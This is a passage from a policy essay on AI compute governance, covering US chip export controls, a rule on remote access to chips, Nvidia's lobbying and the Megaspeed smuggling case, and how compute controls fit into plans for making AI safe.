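Safety campaigners criticised the leaked draft bill as too weak. thezvi collects their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law, because it would override state powers and make it very hard for the federal government to stop a model. Charlie Bullock found it fairly reasonable but was surprised that it did not require auditors to have a government licence. He expects that without this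 requirement, auditors will compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

These complaints fit the draft better than the charge that Anthropic wanted to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would have little reason to write light duties and a high bar for blocking models. The draft looks more like the weak federal law that Brennan and colleagues had warned about. But Amodei has moved away from what his critics expected on liability. Townhall noted that his September essay left out product liability, but in the November essay, which thezvi quotes, he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued.

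### Unequal access between countries

Differences between countries are larger than those between American companies. The United States has about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 and roughly 340 million people. Countries other than the United States and China together have 18 per cent and about 6.4 billion people, so the United States has about 75 times as much compute per person as they do. The gap in actual use is probably smaller because people abroad rent American chips, but their access depends on American companies and laws.

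Export controls and caps on chip production can widen this gap, but compute thresholds do not, since they take chips from nobody. A cap would hold back countries that have barely started to build data centres, much as it would new companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's September plan on these grounds, calling it an attempt to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The plan did combine a slowdown with continued chip controls on China. Poorer countries have a similar complaint but less power to press it. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving subsidised capacity for them, which would give them access to compute but no say in the rules.

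### Remedies

Exempting small companies is the easiest remedy and directly reduces their compliance costs. Lawmakers could also phase in duties as revenue grows, so that a company does not face the full cost as soon as it passes $500 million. Exemptions do little about caps or a regulator's preference for companies it already knows.

Public compute helps researchers and small firms that cannot afford chips. Current programmes are too small to produce a competitor to the leading developers, but they could weaken those developers' influence over the rules by training independent experts whom regulators can consult.

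Competition law is best suited to agreements between leading companies. If Congress allowed developers to coordinate on safety, it could limit the permission to named safety measures, give it an expiry date and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Authorities could also monitor whether the five companies that own most AI compute rent it to rivals on fair terms, though neither step would lower the cost of an audit.

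### What would show entrenchment

The five largest owners of AI compute were already gaining share before California's law took effect, when few other compute rules applied. This supports Amodei's view that AI concentrates power without regulation. Growing concentration alone therefore can't prove that compute rules cause it, and researchers have to look for a change in the trend.

If many developers stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold, or sold themselves to a larger company as they neared $500 million in revenue, the rules would probably be discouraging growth. Researchers could also count how many new companies pass 10^26 operations each year and compare what large and small developers spend on compliance as a share of revenue.

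Where approval is required, agencies could publish separate wait times and refusal rates for established and new applicants. If Amodei is right that pacing helps challengers, the lag of about four months behind the best closed models should shrink once the leaders slow down. If the lag grows while the leaders' profits rise, the critics who called pacing a cartel will have a much stronger case.

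## Is the purpose safety or advantage over rivals?

The complaint that compute rules protect whoever is ahead applies to countries as well as companies. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and leads the effort to keep them from China. A chip ban can make AI safer or help one country beat another, and its supporters often want different things from it.

| | Safety | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
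| Whom it binds | Every developer that could train a dangerous model, including the government's own companies | The rival's companies and anyone who supplies them |
| What counts as success | Nobody trains such a model before adequate safeguards exist | The lead in compute or capability grows, or at least lasts |
| What it asks of rivals | To accept the same limits and let outsiders check | To go without chips |

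If China offered to cap its training runs and admit inspectors, a government that wanted safety would have a reason to relax its chip controls in return, but one that wanted an advantage over China would keep them.

Some people defend a lead over rivals as a means to safety. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the version of this argument held by Anthropic and its allies. They expect AI systems to start building their own successors soon, and think the United States can risk slowing its developers only if China slows down too. On this view, the controls make AI safer only if the leader gives up part of its lead to slow down.

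### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Lawfare's *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls* quotes him as saying it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This broke with the policy of the 1990s, when officials kept raising the limit on computer exports.

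BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Suppliers needed a licence to send leading AI chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. According to Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, the rule also covered chips made abroad with any American equipment, which meant all of them. The rule restricted sales of chipmaking machines and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

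BIS's two main reasons were that China was using such chips to design weapons and plan military operations, and to keep its citizens under surveillance. Both concern the Chinese government's use of AI, and neither would justify limiting an American developer. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* points out that most earlier controls had been agreed with allies and covered goods much closer to weapons, whereas here the United States acted alone, against one country, and restricted commercial products.

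The 2022 limits applied only to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap that October. It set limits using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, the new rule replaced connection speed with performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China.

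In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) went much further. This "AI Diffusion Rule" would have required licences worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could import freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal, and every other country would get a default allocation of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s), or up to twice that if its government made security commitments.

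The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American law.

President Trump then began to treat access to chips as something he could sell. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China. It relented in July, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that China could also buy the much more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review.

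The H200 rule, as published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States and requires Chinese buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that a laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export and that the government takes 25 per cent of the price. The volume cap protects an American lead, and the screening might prevent some misuse. The payment does neither, because taking a share of the price doesn't make a chip less dangerous.

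Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so the orders roughly equalled all of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the Chinese government stopped the imports. By April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the US commerce secretary.

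### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly to serve such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), its main provision requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum over all the chips involved. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

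An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the limit works out as follows:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review gives the same number of H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 758 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year. A Chinese company could legally rent enough chips at one site to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on those chips. The limit also affects companies that only run models, because 758 H100s would fill 95 standard servers, enough to hold 47 copies of a one-terabyte model.

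The rule counts "linked data centres" as one, so dividing the chips among several buildings that share work over a network does not avoid the limit. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

Sellers must obtain a data centre's checks on its own clients, including whether anyone in China owns or controls a client. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a violation. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

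A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever its use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs, although both must follow the limit on serving Chinese customers.

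Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance of 1 December. BIS will decide on licences case by case.

One of the rule's two large gaps is an exemption for data centres that provide compute only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, or cannot tell video ranking from model training, much of the capacity at those sites could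 stay in use.

The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, predicts that Chinese customers will move from Johor to Northern Virginia. That would defeat a policy meant to deny them compute. It would matter less to a government concerned with safety, which could inspect a data centre in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor.

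### Doubts about legal authority

BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service and that its rules covered only goods, software and technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill.

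The new rule is meant to avoid the problem by regulating chips according to what a data centre will do with them. This approach is reasonable for new sales, because American export law has long restricted goods by their end use. It is harder to apply to chips already abroad. BIS says a switch to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips never move. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt existing providers from.

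BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. Its rule of that year covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and it now says this always included a data centre where Chinese companies used more than half of the compute. It wants companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. They have good grounds to object, because BIS asked the public in October 2023 how it should treat cloud computing, which suggests that the question was still open (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors*, 2023).

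### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train frontier models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April it had estimated the overall share at more than a third. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts that share at nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

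In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 per cent of this rented compute that the rule blocks delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. If the rule blocked 60 per cent, China would reach a given amount of compute a little over six months later. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can copy methods and distil American models.

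The rule will hurt small developers most. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get first choice of Chinese ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no other business to fund them through a long wait. A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Licences and weak enforcement could make the loss much smaller.

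### Rhodium's scenarios and Chinese chip production

Rhodium Group compares the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad. In its transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed rentals and withdraws the H200 licences.

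| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement roughly doubles the gap in 2027, when China still makes few chips of its own. By 2030 Chinese production matters more, and under strict enforcement the gap is between 5x and 17x, depending on how many chips China makes. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the White House keeps changing its advisers.

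China's production is still small. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Jordamøn. Even if each one matched an H100, they would equal about 3 per cent of the 25 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers worldwide might sell that year. SMIC, the state-backed company that manufactures Huawei's chips, planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026 and was testing a 5-nanometre process. (Smaller numbers denote newer manufacturing generations, which fit more circuits on a chip.)

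Progress depends on chip quality as well as quantity. McGuire argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, published in October 2025, that Huawei had probably stalled at 7 nanometres. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, combined two older processors and nearly matched an H100 on paper, but he thought it performed considerably worse in practice. Memory is another bottleneck. China's CXMT has begun making a type of fast memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

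Chinese companies also design chips for foreign factories to make. The November rule restricts this, and ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese customers. Lin quotes analysts who expect Huawei's chips to replace some of the rented ones by 2027.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics say the controls have made Chinese chips better. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, recalls that Nvidia dominated the Chinese market five years ago and that Chinese developers wrote their software for its chips. The controls then gave Huawei customers who had no other supplier to turn to. Huawei's executives have acknowledged that American policy helped. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose supporters include corporations.

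Huawei grew after 2022, but we can't tell how much it would have grown without the controls, since China's government wanted a domestic chip industry in any case. Beijing's refusal of the H200 weakens the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent, because a country can't become dependent on chips it refuses. Castro would answer that Beijing learned from four years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but then loosening the controls now wouldn't restore much leverage.

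Chinese companies have been keener on American chips than their government has. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s to use in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. American chips still give Washington some influence over these companies, even if the Chinese government is willing to do without the chips.

Rhodium's figures help test the critics' argument. If Chinese production grows fast only because of strict enforcement, and would have grown slowly under a transactional policy, the gap in 2030 is 5x under either policy. In every other combination of growth rates, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap. On these numbers the controls do not backfire by 2030, though in the worst case the United States would have given up the revenue and gained nothing by then. The self-reliance argument is stronger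 for the years after 2030, when a successful Chinese industry could supply other countries too.

James Sanders of CNAS, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, expects China to remain a fast follower as long as the United States keeps its advantage in compute.

Whether a bigger lead makes AI safer depends on what American developers do with it. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a six-month delay would leave time for two or three such waits. But export controls do not require any American company to wait. If the leading companies spend the extra time competing with one another, the controls will have given them an advantage over foreign rivals without making AI safer.

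### Can rivals still agree on safety?

The two countries would probably need a joint agreement to slow AI development for long. A cap on new chips or data centres would preserve the existing ratio between them, so China would have to accept a permanent 7x or 12x disadvantage. Its public reactions suggest it would refuse. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, has attacked Amodei's plan on similar grounds, and the dispute over backdoors in the H20 suggests Beijing would also distrust American monitoring devices.

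Chinese developers also describe a race. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

Export controls do not rule out agreements between rivals. Washington and Moscow signed the START treaty in 1991 while CoCom was still restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But the two had roughly equal nuclear arsenals, and CoCom had not created that balance. Chip controls are meant to create an imbalance in computing power, which is what an AI treaty would limit.

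The controls could also give Washington something to trade. It could, for example, offer China access to chips in return for inspections, but only while China wants the chips and only if Washington has not already traded that access for something else. Julian Gewirtz, another former Biden official, worried that Trump would discuss the November rule with Xi Jinping soon after it appeared and would face people who wanted it withdrawn. If Trump gave up the rule for a concession on soybeans or tariffs, Washington could no longer trade it for inspections.

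Inspections would be easier if both countries used chips from the same few makers. A registry at TSMC or location software from Nvidia can cover chips that Chinese companies buy or rent abroad, but not those that SMIC makes for Huawei. If strict controls push Chinese developers onto domestic chips, inspectors will depend much more on Beijing's cooperation to count them.

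## Who lobbies over compute controls, and what have they won?

Controls on AI chips determine who can make some very large sales. Before Washington tightened the controls, Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and China once supplied 13 per cent of the company's revenue, according to CNA's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026.

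| Group | What it gains or loses from controls | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, above all Nvidia | Lose sales to China | Permission to sell older chips there, lighter licence terms, no compulsory tracking |
| American cloud companies | Lose Chinese tenants abroad, but gain when foreign competitors need licences | Freedom to build abroad; for some, first claim on scarce chips |
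| AI developers | Gain when Chinese competitors are short of compute | Anthropic wants tighter controls |
| Security officials | Keep a military and intelligence lead | A ban on selling the best chips, limits on rentals |
| Safety groups | Gain time and tools for verification | Location checks on exported chips |
| Importing states such as Malaysia | Lose data-centre investment | Continued access to chips, in return for promises to stop diversion |
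| Chinese companies | Lose the best chips; Huawei gains customers | Softer conditions on sales |

Officials within the government often disagree about compute controls, as do companies within the industry. In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials stopped a plan to sell China a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, supported selling the older H200, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*. Among companies, Anthropic wants to use America's lead in compute while it lasts, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to keep China dependent on American chips, according to Rhodium Group. Each company would profit from the policy it recommends, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia sells to them.

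### What the lobbying records show

Nvidia reported spending $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025. Its lobbyists increased from four to 34 over the same period, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The 2024 figure is less certain. The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence tests America's AI chip* cites a report that Nvidia spent less than $500,000 that year, which would make the rise from 2024 to 2025 roughly tenfold or more. It also puts 2025 spending lower, at more than $3 million, possibly because that report came out before the year's last filings.

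The Semiconductor Industry Association spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, its highest annual total. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, sits on its board. A former official of the association told CBS News that Teter came to dominate the group, and that Nvidia would not let it even acknowledge the government's security concerns. Nvidia replied that Teter is "forthright" and respectful.

These sums are small compared with the sales at stake, since five million dollars is a ten-thousandth of Huang's estimate for the Chinese market. The association's political committee gave the most to Michael McCaul, a Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with $11,000 over ten years. He has long called for stricter controls on technology for China, so the money had no obvious effect.

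Lobbying records also omit some of the most important contacts. American law generally counts an employee as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their work time for that employer on lobbying, so a chief executive's conversations with the president usually go unreported. Lobbying totals also leave out gifts such as the $25 million that Nvidia donated to the White House ballroom, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). No public evidence ties that gift to a decision on chips.

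Supporters of controls also spend money. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group whose aims include export controls on AI chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "misguided" when the Biden administration announced it in January 2025. Oracle also attacked it, and Microsoft later asked the Trump administration to relax the limits on countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

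The rule's opponents got what they asked for, but lobbying may not have been decisive. Trump had been revoking Biden's AI policies since his first day in office, and when BIS made the announcement, he was visiting Gulf states that wanted more chips.

The victory was also incomplete. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, and the same document restricted remote access. WilmerHale points out that the old rule had let companies export more than twice the new limit of 12 million TPP without a licence.

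### The H20 and the H200

The evidence of influence is much better for Nvidia's sales to China, because some of the participants described the bargaining.

In early April 2025 BIS was about to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, but the White House put the plan on hold after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) attributes this account to anonymous sources, one of whom linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centres. The government still imposed a licence requirement later that month, so the dinner delayed the restriction only briefly, if at all.

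Huang had more success in July. He told Trump that restrictions would push China towards self-reliance, and offered to invest as much as $500 billion in the United States. The administration agreed to allow H20 sales shortly after the two men met, according to *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In August Trump demanded 20 per cent of the revenue in exchange for the licences, and Huang offered 15. Trump recounted this conversation at a news conference, which is more direct evidence of Nvidia's influence than the timing of the decision.

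Beijing tried to influence Nvidia in turn. Chinese officials approved a $35 billion deal involving American makers of chip-design software and froze an inquiry into a deal Nvidia had already completed. According to the Journal, they hoped Huang would keep lobbying Washington for looser controls.

Many in Congress rejected Nvidia's argument. In a July letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited an official estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. The committee thought this was too few to replace the H20s.

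Trump approved H200 exports to China in December, about a week after another meeting with Huang. The timing suggests that Huang influenced the decision, but officials had reportedly also concluded that Huawei's best system matched one of Nvidia's. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) questioned that assessment in a second letter.

Nvidia then tried to loosen the conditions on these sales. BIS wanted sellers to know their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. On a January 2026 call with more than a dozen officials, Nvidia's Teter mentioned a meeting with Trump and said, "He wants this to go fast." Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) takes this account from the news site Semafor. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies and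 that four departments approve the final terms.

Chinese buyers also commented on the conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, sent him a draft. Teter said he collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, then presented their position to several American agencies at Kessler's request. This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. It shows that the companies had access, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* notes that nobody has established whether Commerce accepted their edits.

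For months Nvidia could not use the permission it had won, because Beijing held back the imports. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, enough for one buyer to do nine training runs a year of 10^26 operations each. The first official confirmation that shipments had begun came at a congressional hearing in July, according to Legis1.

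### Bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, which would have had priority as buyers, supported it. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Nvidia had lobbied hard against it, but the White House also opposed it, so it is difficult to say how much Nvidia's lobbying mattered.

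Nvidia also worked against the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks. Former congressional staff told Semafor that in 2025 the company called such checks impossible without entirely new technology. Nvidia's own location software later undermined that claim. One former staffer said a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. The bill was still not law 19 months after its introduction, but most bills in Congress never pass, so the delay is weak evidence of Nvidia's influence. Congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the defence bill only after the Megaspeed scandal.

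The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate did not, and BIS went ahead with its own rule on rentals in November. In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would block licences to export advanced chips to China for 30 months. It has not become law either.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to trade records reviewed by Bloomberg and cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and prosecutors have not charged it.

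The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement, summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), that the inquiry began in 2024. They said Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month.

In late summer 2025 Teter called Kessler about the inquiry, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, Hindustan Times). He wanted to know whether BIS had been involved in Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive, which it had not. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, a restriction that applied to no other company. Teter also contacted the investigators directly and asked one for a meeting, but the investigator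 declined. Kessler told them to keep following normal procedure in the case. Late in the year the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work, and the inquiry stalled.

Nvidia says it contacted Commerce to provide information and help stop smuggling. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* cautions that the order of events does not prove that Nvidia received favourable treatment or caused the transfer to Justice. According to the Wall Street Journal, some Justice officials worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had tainted the investigation. If that worry led to the transfer, Teter's call delayed the BIS inquiry without anyone doing Nvidia a favour.

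BIS also added no companies to its Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Companies on the list need a licence that BIS normally refuses. The government also held back listings of DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. A general wish to avoid confrontation with Beijing may therefore explain part of the delay over Megaspeed.

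Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with the Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, and Nvidia says Teter did not know of the relationship when he called Kessler. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump assured it that his return would not threaten national security. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that hours later Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. One was a unit of Alibaba, which denied diverting restricted chips.

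In December Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips into China, though a year earlier he had said the company had found no diversion. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the investigations told NPR that the department does not view the company as a target.

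### Relying on one supplier

BIS depended on Nvidia for much of what it knew about Megaspeed. Nvidia held the sales records and had inspected the data centres, and it told the government that the hardware was where it should be. Bloomberg then found that Nvidia's inventory calculations had missed 50,000 chips sold through other hardware companies, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Even if these chips were only as fast as H100s, they could perform six training runs a year of 10^26 operations each. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but did not say how many chips were there.

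Nvidia's "no sell" list did not stop deliveries either. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Teter testified that he ordered a block on sales in October, four months after the date in the government's statement, and that Nvidia might not have told the manufacturers that sell servers with its chips.

The market concentration that makes chips easy to control also gives Nvidia leverage over its regulator. Officials need its records and technical advice, and they cannot punish it severely without hurting most of the American AI industry. If there were many suppliers, penalising one would do much less damage. Trump said publicly that he considered Huang's return critical to the country's economic security.

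Concentration also helps the government when Nvidia cooperates. The company could require overseas cloud providers to use location software without waiting for Congress, which no small supplier could have done across the industry. Nvidia does not always get its way, as Rubio's opposition to the Blackwell sale showed. BIS said the November rule on remote access was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so other departments can act when BIS hesitates. Outsiders were also able to check Nvidia's figures against Malaysia's customs data, and an importing state could routinely share such data with BIS.

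### Does BIS have enough staff?

Enforcement may also be weak because BIS lacks staff and money. The bureau lost senior staff in early 2025, including the government's most experienced export-control official, and a source told NPR that the shortage was delaying new rules. In July 2026 Kessler described the enforcement unit as overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million, just over a quarter of the value of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported in a single month.

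A staff shortage can explain slow rules and missed smuggling, but not why investigators already working on Megaspeed needed permission to contact Nvidia, or why their case stalled when, according to Bloomberg's sources, they had enough evidence to proceed. Having few inspectors also forces BIS to rely more on the supplier's own checks. More money would reduce that reliance if BIS spent it on inspectors and independent trade data, but investigators would still need protection from officials negotiating sales with the same company.

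Congress will have more chances to find out what happened. Lutnick is due to testify privately to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the Megaspeed case, and they take control of both chambers in January.

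## How does compute control fit into plans for making AI safe?

People who support controls on chips often disagree about what the controls are for, because they have different theories of change. A theory of change explains how an action leads step by step to a goal, and what has to be true for each step to work. Writing out the steps shows how much a plan assumes. If a plan has five steps and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about a one in three chance of working.

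*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) uses the term for Anthropic's own strategy. The company builds AI carefully, customers and recruits reward it for doing so, and competitors copy its practices to keep up. This strategy doesn't involve compute control, but each of the following plans needs it for at least one step.

| Plan | Main proponents | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier developers | Sastry and colleagues; Amodei | A compute threshold selects the most powerful models; developers test them and report the results; a regulator blocks dangerous ones |
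| A lead spent on safety | Amodei | Export controls keep rivals short of chips; the leaders can slow down without being overtaken; they use the time to make their models safer |
| Denial and deterrence | Hendrycks and colleagues | Governments keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states; great powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects; no state tries to dominate the rest |
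| International cap on training | Scher and colleagues | States put their chips in monitored sites; they ban large training runs; nobody builds superintelligence before it is safe |
| Tracking now, restraint later | Barnett | Governments find out where the chips are; evidence of danger grows; they are still able to impose a cap |

### Rules for frontier developers

This plan relies least on compute control. A regulator uses training compute to decide which models to examine, and cloud providers' records to help check what developers report. The threshold only has to work while the most dangerous models take unusually large amounts of compute, and legislators can change it. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

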